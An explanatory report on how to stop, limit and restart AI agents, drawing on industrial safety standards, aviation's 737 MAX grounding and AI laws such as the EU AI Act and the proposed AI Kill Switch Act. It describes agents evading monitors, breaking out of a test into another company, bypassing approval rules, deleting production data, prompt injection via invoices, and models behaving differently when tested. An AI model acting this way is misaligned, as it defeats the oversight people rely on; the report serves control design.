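The result depends heavily on the uncertain assumption that no attacker has found a way past the developer's monitor. If one has, the probability of missed detection rises from 0.05 to 1, and only the bank's limit remains to stop the payments. An unstopped series of payments would then occur once in 40 years instead of once in 510. The manufacturer can decide whether that rate is acceptable without knowing how likely such an attacker is.

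When plants can't measure reliability well, they limit how much reliability anyone may claim. IEC 61511 doesn't let a plant assume that an ordinary control system will cause a danger less often than about once in eleven years, unless the system meets the standard. HSE's figures for operators limit claims in the same way. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by assuming that any AI monitor misses at least one danger in ten, however well it does in tests. Under that rule, the remote stop in the second design would have a PFD of 0.13, and the design would fail again. The manufacturer would need a better spending limit, with a PFD below 0.04 instead of 0.05.

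Developers can check some of the numbers with drills. Under IEC 61511, failure data should support a claim with at least 70% confidence. At that level, 12 successful drills in a row support a PFD of 0.1, and 120 support a PFD of 0.01. At 95% confidence, the same claims need 29 and 299 successful drills. Hundreds of automated tests of the link are easy to run, but few companies will hold 120 night-time drills to test how their staff respond to an alarm. A claim that people decide in time in 99% of cases will therefore usually lack direct evidence. Drills also test only the situations that somebody has thought of. A team that plays the attacker can look for others, but a list of successful attacks doesn't give a failure rate.

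Experience can also show that an estimate of how often the danger arises was wrong. Under the guidance to IEC 61511, plants should compare the actual number of demands on a safety system with the expected number. If the manufacturer expected to need a stop once every two years and needed three in the first year, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, because a correct estimate would produce three or more in a year only about 1.4% of the time. At three demands a year, the safeguards that passed at one demand every two years would let through an unstopped series about once in 85 years.

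## What the stop should do, and how service resumes

A stop can work every time and still cause a disaster if it leaves the system in a dangerous condition. On the night of 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood unattended on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Perez points out that regulators responded by addressing how to secure a stopped train, not the decision to stop it.

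A system's safe state is the condition in which it does no harm once stopped, and engineers define it in advance. For an AI agent, this state is often something other than "off".

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. As Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains, they differ in what happens to the power. The last column of this table is only an analogy, because the standard is about machines:

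| Category | What happens | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Kill the program and cancel all its keys immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | Complete or abandon the current step cleanly, then cancel the keys |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | Pause the agent but leave its keys valid |

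Cutting the power is simple, but a heavy wheel may keep spinning for minutes, while a powered motor can brake it. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robots stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered. Schneider Electric notes that the categories a machine needs depend on its risk assessment. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies but category 2 is not, presumably because a machine with powered motors can start moving again. A paused AI agent with valid access keys has the same weakness, since anything that restarts the program also restores its ability to act.

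Chemical plants need more than a choice between these categories. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. If a reactor's contents give off heat, for example, operators might shut off the feed, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and then turn off the pumps. Under US law, a court that halts work because of an imminent danger must still let the company stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

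### Limits short of a shutdown

An agent can also be dangerous in one respect and useful in others. A developer or deployer can then restrict it instead of shutting it down:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves running | Whom it disrupts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower operation | Harm that builds up through speed, such as hundreds of wrong payments before anyone looks | Every kind of action, including a single disastrous one | Users with deadlines |
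| Approval before each consequential action | Actions that a careful reviewer would recognise as wrong | Reading, drafting and anything that nobody classed as consequential | Reviewers, and users who need work done overnight |
| Loss of particular tools | Whatever the agent did with those tools | Its other tools, some of which may achieve the same thing | Users whose tasks need those tools |
| Read-only operation | Payments, deletions and other changes | Bad advice, and leaks of anything the agent can read | Users who rely on it to complete work |
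| Pause with work saved | New steps by the agent | Transactions already sent, and any sub-agents or scheduled jobs that nobody has paused | All its users, though they can resume later |
| Full shutdown | Everything the agent does through its model, program and keys | Effects it has already had, and jobs that don't depend on it | All its users, who may also lose unfinished work |

Each of these limits suits different harms, so they can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. Slowing an agent down is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm about payments, because it gives people more time to respond with little disruption. It does almost nothing against an agent that might delete a database, because one command is enough. Read-only operation would prevent the deletion, but the agent could still read confidential records in the database.

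A developer that sells only access to a model can't impose the middle options, because they depend on the customer's program. The developer receives the list of tools with each request, so it could refuse to serve agents that have a payment tool, but it would have to recognise the tool from a name and description that the customer wrote. To make the middle options work, developers have to agree on them with customers beforehand, for example through a standard signal that switches the program to read-only mode.

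### Few controls between delegation and shutdown

Many users seem to have only the two extremes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, for agent products, tags and titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, and 695 remained after the researchers checked each against its news reports.

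Two of the researchers then sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, which they had developed from the incidents themselves. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each contribution the agent made (453 incidents) or the agent took the lead (242). Four of the twelve kinds concern stopping an agent or undoing its work, and one incident can count under several:

| Failure | Incidents | Person involved throughout | Agent in the lead |
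| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and it did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that users can give an agent authority but have almost no way to limit it afterwards. When the design company Figma found that its Make Design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, it disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower control. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas a read-only version would have given him a list.

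Some of the incidents also show the limits of a graded response. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and its backups in about nine seconds. It used a key issued for managing internet domains that could also delete data. No one could have chosen a suitable limit in that time, so only a narrower key would have helped. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent got past a rule requiring two people to approve production changes because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

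The study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are. It covers only published incidents, and the researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. They checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed more than 200 overall. They also relied on news reports to infer that intermediate controls were missing, and did not count how many products lacked them. Such reports rarely describe every setting a user had, so some of these controls may have existed without the user finding them.

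### Stopping a batch of payments

Suppose a manufacturer's agent is working through 200 supplier payments when staff discover that a fraudster has replaced one supplier's bank details with their own. The agent has started two sub-agents, one to match invoices with orders and one to send payments to the bank. An ordinary script, which doesn't use an AI model, resends failed payments every hour. The bank has confirmed 112 payments, eight of them to the fraudster. Three more have reached the bank but are not yet confirmed, and 85 are unsent.

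If the developer simply stops serving the model, the agents can't request any more payments, but the script keeps running. At the next full hour it may treat the three unconfirmed payments as failures and pay those suppliers twice. Perez warns that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop must deal with each of them. Here that could mean the following steps:

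1. Revoke the key that can send payments, but keep a separate key that can only read the account. The agents and the script can no longer pay anyone, while staff can still see what the bank has done.
2. Halt the main agent before its sub-agents, because it could otherwise start new ones. Then suspend the hourly script and any other scheduled jobs.
3. Save the evidence before switching off any machine. This includes the agents' instructions, the invoices they read, the requests they made, the bank's replies, the version of the model and the time of each step.
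4. Finish what is half done. Staff ask the bank what happened to the three unconfirmed payments instead of resending them. They also enter the 112 confirmed payments in the accounts, so that nobody pays those invoices again.
5. Reverse the eight payments to the fraudster as far as possible. The bank can cancel any that are still in its queue. For the others it must ask the receiving bank, and the money may be gone.
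6. Give the 85 unsent payments to a person, who checks the bank details and pays the urgent ones by hand.

The system is in a safe state when no agent can make payments, the accounts match the bank's records, and somebody is responsible for the urgent invoices. The developer can do only a small part of this, but its refusal to serve the model can include a code that triggers a shutdown routine in the manufacturer's program. That routine then revokes the payment key and suspends the jobs. It should be conventional software, because an agent under suspicion shouldn't be in charge of its own shutdown.

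Staff also should not resume the saved work just because it is there. If one of the invoices contained hidden instructions, the agent's saved notes may contain them too, and resuming would restart the fraud.

The manufacturer also has to tell people what is going on. In 2013 a carriage on the London Underground filled with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw little response and the doors stayed shut, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An accounts department that sees payments stop without explanation might take a similar risk, such as running the whole batch again.

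### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Someone then has to decide when the agent may run again. In July 2026 OpenAI restarted its tests only two days before its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Rules for AI offer little help with this decision. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained when operation may resume.

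Aviation has a much more developed practice. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model on 13 March 2019. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, so the order was a controlled stop. It remained in force for 20 months.

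Boeing designed the repair and had to show that it met the rules, but the FAA (2020) made every finding of compliance itself. The FAA also set up an advisory board of specialists who had not worked on the original approval, some of them from NASA and the US Air Force. The board raised eleven points that had to be settled before the aircraft could fly again, including how an error had got into one of Boeing's safety analyses.

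The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the 737 MAX separately. It had relied heavily on the American approval the first time, and according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. This time EASA's own staff tested the aircraft in flight and in simulators, as its director, Patrick Ky, stresses in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

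The FAA reviewed much more than a demonstration that the new software worked. It spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, in which it ran about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analyzed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's. Inspectors audited how Boeing had written the software, and airline crews flew simulated failures. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once per event, and never so far that the pilots can't counteract it.

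The reviewers also looked for other ways the same accident could happen and found two. A rare flight computer fault or damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that MCAS controls. Neither had caused the crashes, so if the regulators had asked only whether Boeing had fixed the known fault, the aircraft would have returned to service with both faults.

After the design was approved, airlines still had to install the changes, test the sensors and retrain their pilots before returning each aircraft to service. EASA (2020) also called for a flight without passengers before each aircraft resumed commercial service, and temporarily barred the autopilot from certain high-precision landings. Inspectors would examine in person every aircraft built since the grounding, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

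However, the regulators let the aircraft return while the Ethiopian investigation was still open. One of EASA's conditions, which Wings Magazine lists, was only that the two accidents were "sufficiently understood". EASA also wanted a further safeguard against sensor failures, but Fortune (2020) reported that it would take 20 to 24 months to develop, and Ky considered the aircraft safe enough without it. EASA thus required some repairs before the restart, allowed other improvements to follow, and kept monitoring the aircraft in service.

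### Evidence for restarting an agent

Most stopped agents don't need the kind of review the 737 MAX went through before it flew again. If a monitor has paused one agent by mistake, an employee can check the alarm and restart it. That kind of review is better suited to a defect that affects every customer or could seriously hurt people. The developer should then have to show that the fault is gone, because it knows the system best, and somebody who didn't approve the original release should check the evidence. The developer loses money every day the service is down, so it shouldn't be the only judge.

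For the payment agent, the developer or deployer would first reproduce the failure in the stopped version, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change has fixed it. They would then try the repaired version on the same invoice and on many variations, and look for other ways a fraudster could change a supplier's details. Next they would run the agent on copies of old invoices with no access to the bank, the equivalent of a flight without passengers. After that it could return with a person approving every payment, then with a low spending limit, and finally with its normal powers. Anthropic also restored Claude Fable 5 in stages, after training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the government's order.

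A trial run alone is weak evidence that a rare fault has been fixed. If the fault affects one invoice in 5,000 and the repair has done nothing, there is a 37% chance that 5,000 test invoices will go through without a problem. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 15,000 invoices. Tests that recreate the conditions of the failure are much more informative, provided somebody knows what those conditions were.

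Boeing's engineers could trace the crashes to a sensor and a few rules in a program, but often nobody can identify such a cause for an AI model's mistake. Further training may remove the mistake in the tested cases but change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the developer also has to repeat tests that the old version passed. Good test results may be less reliable than they seem because, as Perez notes, models in experiments often suspect that they are being tested. These are reasons to bring an agent back with less power than it had before and to rely for longer on limits outside the model.

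Unlike Boeing, AI developers can often return customers to the previous version within hours if an update caused the fault. That version has a record of real use, but developers still need to check that it doesn't have the same fault, or a security hole that the update had fixed.

### The case for a single switch

Finely graded controls take time to use and are easy to get wrong, and the 737 MAX provides some evidence of this. A faulty sensor could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall. Foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA had six pilots try this in 42 simulator test cases. They eventually pulled the breaker, but they couldn't do it while properly strapped in or without neglecting their main duties, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, a pilot pulled the wrong breaker,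 which silenced the warning but created new hazards that nobody noticed.

The FAA decided that the option was more dangerous than the noise. EASA had seen the same data from Boeing but allowed it, because its own simulator sessions had shown that the original procedure overloaded the crew. The regulators disagreed about how much the false warning endangered the flight. Both accepted that a selective control can be worth having, but the FAA's test shows that its value depends heavily on whether people can find it and use it correctly under pressure.

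A graded response can also be too mild. After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and required pilots to follow a revised procedure if the problem recurred. The second crash came four months later.

These are good arguments against making someone choose among six limits during an emergency, but the stop itself doesn't have to be crude. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger one. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, describes the purpose as the fastest possible shutdown. Still, that single action can start a controlled stop as well as an immediate one. An employee who suspects fraud could press one button, and the program would revoke the payment key, halt the agents and suspend the scheduled jobs in the right order.

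The milder limits are for when there is time to think, such as during an ambiguous alarm or a gradual restart. Each one needs its own tests, so a company is better off with two or three that its staff have practised than with six that they haven't. If an agent is actively evading control, or nobody can tell what it is doing, the company should cut off everything at once and accept the lost work. But if the agent runs physical equipment, such as a reactor's cooling system, a conventional controller needs to take over before anyone cuts the agent off.

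## Who may order a stop

An accounts clerk at a manufacturer may be the first to notice that an agent is paying fraudsters, but only the developer can withdraw the model from every customer. Neither fact establishes who is entitled to demand a stop. Perez finds that ability and authority are badly matched in agentic AI. People with the legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means, and those who see the danger may have neither. Industrial plants have a milder version of this problem and handle it by giving different people different rights.

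### Refusing, recommending and ordering

California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, lets any employee, including contractors' employees, recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the qualified operator. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations also lets all of these employees refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious physical harm. The refinery must document each recommendation and shutdown. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the company must answer written reports in writing within 30 days.

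A recommendation doesn't stop anything by itself, but it puts the decision in front of a particular person and leaves a record, so the refinery can't later claim that nobody raised the danger. An AI developer could copy the arrangement by letting customers, outside security teams and its own staff recommend a stop to an on-duty engineer with the authority to order one. US states have so far adopted only part of this arrangement. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, according to Perez, and large developers must keep an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Neither protection determines who must then decide whether the system keeps running.

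On railways, a passenger's power to stop a train depends on where the train is. On modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes while the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Similarly, a customer's request could immediately pause an agent that drafts letters, but go to a trained operator if the agent controls a cooling system.

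US workplace inspectors have less power to stop a refinery than its own operators do. Under OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of the federal workplace-safety statute, an inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the employer and the workers, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to court. A judge decides whether to order a halt. A temporary order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to act, a worker at risk can sue to make the Secretary petition the court.

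Other regulators can move faster. The US environmental regulator may issue its own emergency order, valid for up to sixty days, when going to court is not feasible. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX without a court order. In the European Union, authorities must prohibit a hazardous plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

A regulator with the power to order a stop doesn't need its own means of stopping the system, because the developer can carry out the order. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla added driver alerts and restrictions through a software update, without taking any of the cars off the road.

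### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system among its provider, its deployer and the person overseeing it. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to let the overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

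Under the EU AI Act, no official may switch off an AI system directly. If a national authority finds that a dangerous system breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and can step in if the company doesn't. The Act defines "recall" to include disabling a system that deployers already use, so an authority can get a running system disabled this way, but only slowly.

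Perez criticises these rules as a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The deployer is also supposed to judge the danger against instructions that the provider wrote. The provider's duties can also move to a company that is less able to carry them out. Suppose a recruitment firm substantially modifies a hosted system for screening job applicants and sells it under its own name. The firm becomes the provider and must disable the system if necessary, but the original developer still runs the model. The developer must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this help mainly for showing that the product meets the rules, not for stopping it.

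As of December 2026, Articles 14, 20 and 26 don't yet bind anyone. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The postponement doesn't cover the European Commission's separate power over general-purpose models, which underlie most agents. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a withdrawal wouldn't stop copies that people have already downloaded. The July amendment also expanded the enforcement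 role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other American rules

Perez finds that no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, and expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September, recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

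State laws mostly require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to intervene. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers, and in some cases the operators of large computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

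The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. As of 5 October, PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed eleven cosponsors (nine Democrats and two Republicans) and no roll-call votes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

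Supporters quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. They also expect developers that can reliably stop their models to win customers in high-stakes markets. Klaassen and Frazier ask of any such proposal who orders the shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would go to a company that offers others AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and that earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could adjust these definitions every year.

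Each company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. After an order, the company would preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify its compliance.

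The answer to the third question is the weakest. The Secretary may act only after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Covered incidents also include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding something from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That last category has no minimum harm, so an agent that pursued the wrong goal in a trivial task might count. An agent that seemed about to kill ten people might not count until it had done so, unless it also fell into another category.

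The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that breaking into another company was not part of the test. Congress should specify in the bill whether the exclusion covers such a breach.

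A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a service might be down for a week before the first review was over. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, and it does not specify when an order expires or what a company must prove to resume service.

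### Seven binding rules out of forty documents

Other countries have done little more. Among the forty documents in Perez's survey, which include standards and company frameworks as well as laws, the seven with binding stop requirements assign the decision very differently:

| Law | Who can demand or must carry out a stop | What sets it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Person overseeing the system, deployer, provider, national authority or Commission, each for different purposes | Mostly a suspected danger or a breach of the rules |
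| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency; the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation that finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act; authorities may also require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
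| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Provider must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | Provider must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it stopped | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours; public lawyers may sue the customer | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

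Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others apply to a service or to a customer's right to use it. No law in the survey covers the chips, the power supply or the rented servers that an agent's program runs on, and none provides for stopping an agent at several points at once.

Under most of these laws, either the regulated company decides whether the conditions for a stop are met, or an authority can act only after it has found a breach. Korea's emergency shutdown has neither limit because the trigger is the danger itself. But any agency head can send the request to a developer, a service provider or a user, so in an emergency each agency might wait for another to act.

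The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. California's motor-vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permits for driverless taxis without an AI-specific law after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The gap is therefore widest for general-purpose software agents, which have no dedicated regulator like those for cars or aircraft.

### Three ways to allocate the authority

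The simplest arrangement is to let only the developer order a stop. The developer can then act within minutes, without first proving its case to an official. But its commercial interests may distort the decision, and if it does nothing, outsiders can only complain. The United States now has roughly this arrangement, apart from powers that Congress created for other purposes.

In June 2026, the US government used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. It isn't settled whether remote access to a model counts as an export. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was, and no independent technical standard or process existed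 to decide between them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a proper framework. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Letting the developer operate the stop but requiring it to obey a government order, as H.R. 9917 would, deals with a reluctant developer but answers only part of Rozenshtein's complaint. The bill defines a trigger and provides for review, but the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, without needing an independent expert to agree. The June order followed a demonstration that someone could bypass the models' safeguards, and that demonstration would probably not have been a covered incident. Since the bill doesn't limit export controls, the government could have issued the same order even if the bill had been law.

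A public authority can be slow or reluctant too. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed a day later, but the FAA, Boeing's home regulator, was the last of the main authorities to act. An AI regulator will usually know less than the FAA did. Under H.R. 9917, a company has 15 days to report an incident, and many agents will have finished their tasks by then. Public orders are therefore most useful against dangers that continue for days while the developer hesitates.

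Stop orders can be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked this "blanket moratorium", partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The court's objection is weaker for AI, because copies of a model share its defects. But customers use those copies with different safeguards. If a defect matters only when an agent can make payments, the order could exempt agents that can't.

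Perez prefers to divide authority, with developers, deployers, cloud companies and others each required to maintain a stop for the part of the system they control. In an emergency, a public agency could order anyone who controls the infrastructure to use their stop, including companies that host models and those that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for resuming and expire after a short period unless renewed. Those affected would get a prompt review. All the companies whose help might be needed would agree to a common plan before deployment.

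This fits agents better than an order to the developer alone, because it could also reach a downloaded model on a rented server, but it is hard to coordinate. When the Conficker computer worm spread from November 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez's common plan is meant to solve this problem, but getting hundreds of firms in several countries to sign one would be difficult. A plan that covers only the developer, the deployer and the main cloud company is more realistic for most systems.

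The agency would also need evidence, most of which belongs to the developer. Perez proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the AI Act requires them to inform the provider first. When a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should also have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline, much as a refinery must answer a worker's hazard report.

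Dividing authority along these lines looks best for immediate stops, since each party can halt its own part without waiting for anyone. The power to compel someone else should be narrower. A public agency should be able to order a stop before a court approves it only if serious harm is imminent, and the order should lapse within days unless an independent reviewer agrees. Without that time limit, a mistaken order could last as long as the agency liked. The limit is risky if the danger is hard to prove, but the agency can renew the order with better evidence.

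### Liability for stopping and for not stopping

The laws in the survey leave open who is liable for a wrongful stop, and H.R. 9917 has no clause on compensating customers. Ordinary contract law covers many of these cases. A customer will usually have no claim if the terms let the developer suspend service for the reason it gives. Otherwise, the suspension may be a breach, though standard terms often limit the damages. A patient harmed because a hospital's agent was stopped has no contract with the developer, and would have to show that the hospital or the developer had been careless.

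Winning a court challenge to a government order may not repair the damage either. After the court blocked the drilling moratorium, the Interior Department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A small firm that depended on a suspended AI model could run out of money long before a court ruled.

The proposed penalties for failing to stop are much clearer. H.R. 9917 would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day a company broke its general duties and up to $20 million for each day it violated the rules on emergency orders. A developer that kept a model running during the five days the Secretary has to reconsider could face $100 million in penalties. The bill contains no penalty for stopping too much, so a cautious developer ordered to suspend one pattern of use might suspend the whole model.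 Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting developers that stop only what the order requires and holding them responsible if they carelessly stop more.

People who make an honest mistake under pressure also need protection, or they will hesitate to order a stop. London's railway byelaws punish anyone who uses an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a false alarm raised in good faith can go unpunished. The same standard would suit an engineer who stops an agent on evidence that later proves wrong. Legal scholars call an employee who takes the blame without having real control a "liability sponge". An on-call engineer becomes one if the company expects a decision within minutes but provides neither the information nor the authority to make it.

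Giving many people the power to stop a system can make it hard to hold anyone responsible. In *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 escalator case, a Maryland court refused to infer that the operator was at fault. Perez links such rulings to the fact that anyone present can press the stop button. Software can avoid this problem by recording who requested each stop, who ordered it and what evidence they had.

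### What contracts can settle

Some customers already ask AI vendors for a contractual means of stopping a system. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. It doesn't require them to agree on how they will help each other stop the system.

A clause that says only that the customer "may request suspension" is too vague to be useful. For the manufacturer's payment agent, the contract could name two people at the manufacturer who may demand a stop at any hour, and a contact at the developer who must carry it out within five minutes without first debating whether it is justified. The manufacturer would bear the cost of a stop it had demanded by mistake. If the developer orders a stop, the contract would list the permitted grounds, require an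 explanation within a day, and specify who pays if none of the grounds applied. It should also cover government orders, since the developer may otherwise owe its customers nothing for the outage, not even help moving to another model.

Small firms can rarely negotiate, so they will have such terms only if the developer includes them in its standard contract or a law requires them. A contract between a developer and its customer gives no rights to an outsider who discovers an attack, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders need a public contact point and a duty on the developer to answer. Only legislation or the developer's published policy can provide these.

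## Who may bypass the stop

Chemical plants need bypasses for several routine jobs. If a technician tests a pressure sensor by feeding it a false high reading, the plant shuts down unless someone has bypassed that sensor first. A pump that shuts off when its flow is too low needs a bypass to start, because there is no flow until it runs. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, also lists repairs and the replacement of faulty instruments.

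AI developers and deployers sometimes need to bypass the stop. Someone testing whether a monitor recognises fraud has to let simulated fraud run without the stop ending the test. An agent that legitimately imports 50,000 customer records on its first day can appear to be stealing data. A faulty monitor may keep halting harmless work until someone repairs it.

How much protection a bypass removes depends on where it sits. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for British offshore inspectors, calls for special care with bypasses of the equipment that carries out a shutdown, such as a valve. If a plant bypasses one sensor, the others can still trigger a shutdown, but a bypassed valve stays open whichever sensor detects the danger. For an agent, ignoring alarms about bulk imports is like bypassing one sensor, while exempting its account from every automatic stop is like bypassing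 the valve and needs a much better reason.

### A bypass from request to removal

Suppose a technician has to replace the pressure sensor of a vessel's trip system while the plant is running. A proper bypass, pieced together from HSE's guide and Elliott's paper, goes roughly like this:

1. **Request.** The technician names the exact sensor, the reason and the expected duration. Mixing up two labels would disable the wrong protection.
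2. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers work out what could go wrong in the meantime. They also check which other bypasses are active, because two harmless ones can be dangerous together.
3. **Substitute protection.** An operator watches a second gauge, ready to shut the plant down by hand, and the plant runs at a lower pressure.
4. **Approval.** A named person with the necessary authority signs. HSE expects a higher level of authorisation for safety-critical equipment.
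5. **Time limit.** The approval expires, and an extension needs a new assessment. HSE's inspectors treat a bypass of an emergency shutdown that lasts longer than one shift as a matter of concern.
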